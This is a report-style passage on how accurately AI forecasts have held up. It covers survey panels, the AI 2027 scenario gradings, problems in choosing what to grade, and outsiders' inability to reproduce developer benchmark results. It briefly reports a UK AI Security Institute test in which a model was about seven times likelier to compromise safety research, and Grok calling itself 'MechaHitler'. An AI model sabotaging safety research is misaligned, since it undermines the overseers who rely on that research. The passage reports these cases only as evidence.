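Epoch AI concludes that the group predicted benchmark results better than real-world effects. Even these enthusiasts expected only about half the actual revenue. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold.

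The group also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores for these forecasts are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the group by, but its biggest error was to underestimate the chance of a higher rating for weapons of mass destruction, the most dangerous of the three categories.

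*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, tells a detailed story in which AI automates coding, then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared it with events up to early 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The average combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation did not reach the scenario's figure for June until October.

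In August the authors graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70–90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast, which would bring automated coding in mid-2027. The scenario's account of mid-2026 was less accurate than its earlier parts. For example, in it China merges its AI projects and gives them top priority, which the authors think hasn't happened. The AI Futures Project, which publishes the gradings, hadn't posted another by late November.

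The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has mostly been too cautious. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than forecast, but only about three more correct answers than the experts expected for 2026. A reader pointed out in a comment that the set had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two correct answers and 33% is five.

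The same panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam's article gives four hours for the same model, which would exceed all three medians. The experts' median implies that the time horizon doubles about every seven months, so they may have been relying on the older, slower trend.

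The most recent review is Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd thinks that nearly everyone, including himself, underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, except the leaders of AI companies, who slightly overestimated it. He had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% by September. His forecast of 6 hours for the METR question seems to be on track. He also reports the LiveCodeBench result as 53%, while the institute reports 33%, perhaps because they used different models or sets of problems.

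When the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 short-range questions from its existential-risk tournament, it found that both superforecasters and subject experts had underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 2025). General caution about technology therefore doesn't seem to explain the underestimates of AI progress.

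### Who does the grading

The choice of which forecasts to check can strongly affect the verdict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions. By September it had settled five, and only one had come true. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This doesn't contradict Todd, since bold individuals' forecasts can be too early while survey forecasts are too late. But an official who saw only one of the two reviews would get the wrong idea.

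The authors of *AI 2027* graded their own work, and their choices made a large difference.

| Choice | Pace compared with the scenario |
|---|---|
| Average of categories such as revenue and computing power | 58–66% |
| Average of the 15 individual predictions | 75% (mean) or 84% (median) |
| 80% time horizon, compared with the graph they first published | 66% |
| 80% time horizon, compared with a trajectory from their 2025 model | 104% |

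Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the average of categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less central. This is a sensible reason, and the average they chose gave them the lower grade. The time horizon has two rows because the original graph contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result, so readers can redo the calculations.

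The higher grade in August isn't good evidence that AI had sped up. By then the authors had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which probably included the poor result on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began. The lower estimate implies that their original starting point was too high, which makes the measured pace since then look slow. They also wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure of public attention to AI, where their prediction was furthest off.

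Grading the written story takes even more judgement. One prediction was that real-world AI incidents would no longer be as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The prediction excluded incidents that users provoked, and its authors couldn't decide how far this one counted. A reader of the post on the online forum LessWrong also complained that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

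A report could avoid most of these problems by publishing its forecasts, the weights and the name of an outside grader with the first edition. The grader should be able to void a question but not replace it with an easier one.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Suppose a panel warns that the chance of a serious hospital attack next year is 30%. The ministry installs backup systems, and no attack succeeds. The forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right and led the ministry to prevent the attack. A low Brier score, which indicates accurate forecasting, is a poor goal for a warning because the panel would presumably rather see the attack prevented than its forecast proved accurate.

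The panel could instead publish two forecasts, such as 30% if the ministry does nothing and 10% if it installs backups by March. If the ministry installed the backups, readers could score the 10% forecast but not the 30% one, and they would know not to count a quiet year against the 30%.

Lifland and colleagues now do something similar. Since August their forecasts have described what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They think this is more informative than guessing how much governments might slow it down. But if governments do slow it down, nobody can score the forecasts, and the forecasters could blame any miss on the slowdown. They could largely solve this by giving a separate probability of a slowdown and defining what would count as one.

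### Results that outsiders can't reproduce

Outsiders often can't check developers' test results, even though these are claims about the present that could in principle be checked straight away. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders can't independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results.

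The reasons outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's scores include its internal testing software, its private evaluation methods, the cost of computing power and settings that outside users can't select. The researchers also found that a background safeguard lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without any notice to users, so an outsider who got a lower score than Anthropic couldn't tell whether the company had exaggerated or the safeguard had switched on. When Simula published its article, outsiders couldn't run the models at all, because Anthropic had shut both down worldwide to comply with a US export order.

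A result that outsiders can't reproduce may still be true. The researchers reviewed documents and didn't test the models. They found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and thought Anthropic disclosed more than either about how its models compared with competitors' and whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

Simula was more critical of how Anthropic presented bad news. The card reports a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, but Simula complains that this result appears with little emphasis beneath a reassuring headline. As with any relative risk, readers also need the starting rate.

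Developers could write their results as testable forecasts. For example, a card could state that an outside evaluator who uses the released model, a named version of the test and $5,000 of computing power will get between 60% and 66%. If the company's best result needed settings that outsiders can't use, the company could report that result separately and let one independent group rerun a random sample of the tasks on the company's premises. This would take time and require some trust on both sides, but it would give regulators a figure that someone other than the company had checked.

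### Claims that nobody needs to score

A report can include more than forecasts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through the future in detail gives people specific hypotheses to think about, even if a particular one is unlikely.

A detailed scenario will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so it would be pointless to grade the story as simply true or false. A health ministry can still use it to discover that all its hospitals rely on the same supplier for their backups, which is worth knowing even if the attack in the story never happens.

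Scoring can also encourage authors to address the wrong questions. An AI company's year-end revenue is easy to forecast and check, while the chance that people lose control of an AI system is hard to estimate and hard to check. If funders judged a report only by its Brier score, its authors would have good reason to write more about revenue. Bengio and colleagues' broad range for progress to 2030 would score badly or could not be scored, but it gives ministers a reason to plan for more than one future.

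The best reason for authors to leave out probabilities is that they don't have any they believe in. Reluctance to be proved wrong is a much worse reason, and readers can't easily tell which one applies. Authors can help by explaining why they left the numbers out and marking which claims they are willing to have scored against what happens.

A report can also combine scenarios with probabilities. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who gave economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public three scenarios for AI progress to 2030. Participants estimated how likely each scenario was and how fast the economy would grow in it. Even with rapid progress, every group except the AI specialists expected growth of no more than 4% a year. A finance minister can plan for all three scenarios now, and in 2030 readers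 can check the growth forecast for the scenario closest to what happened.
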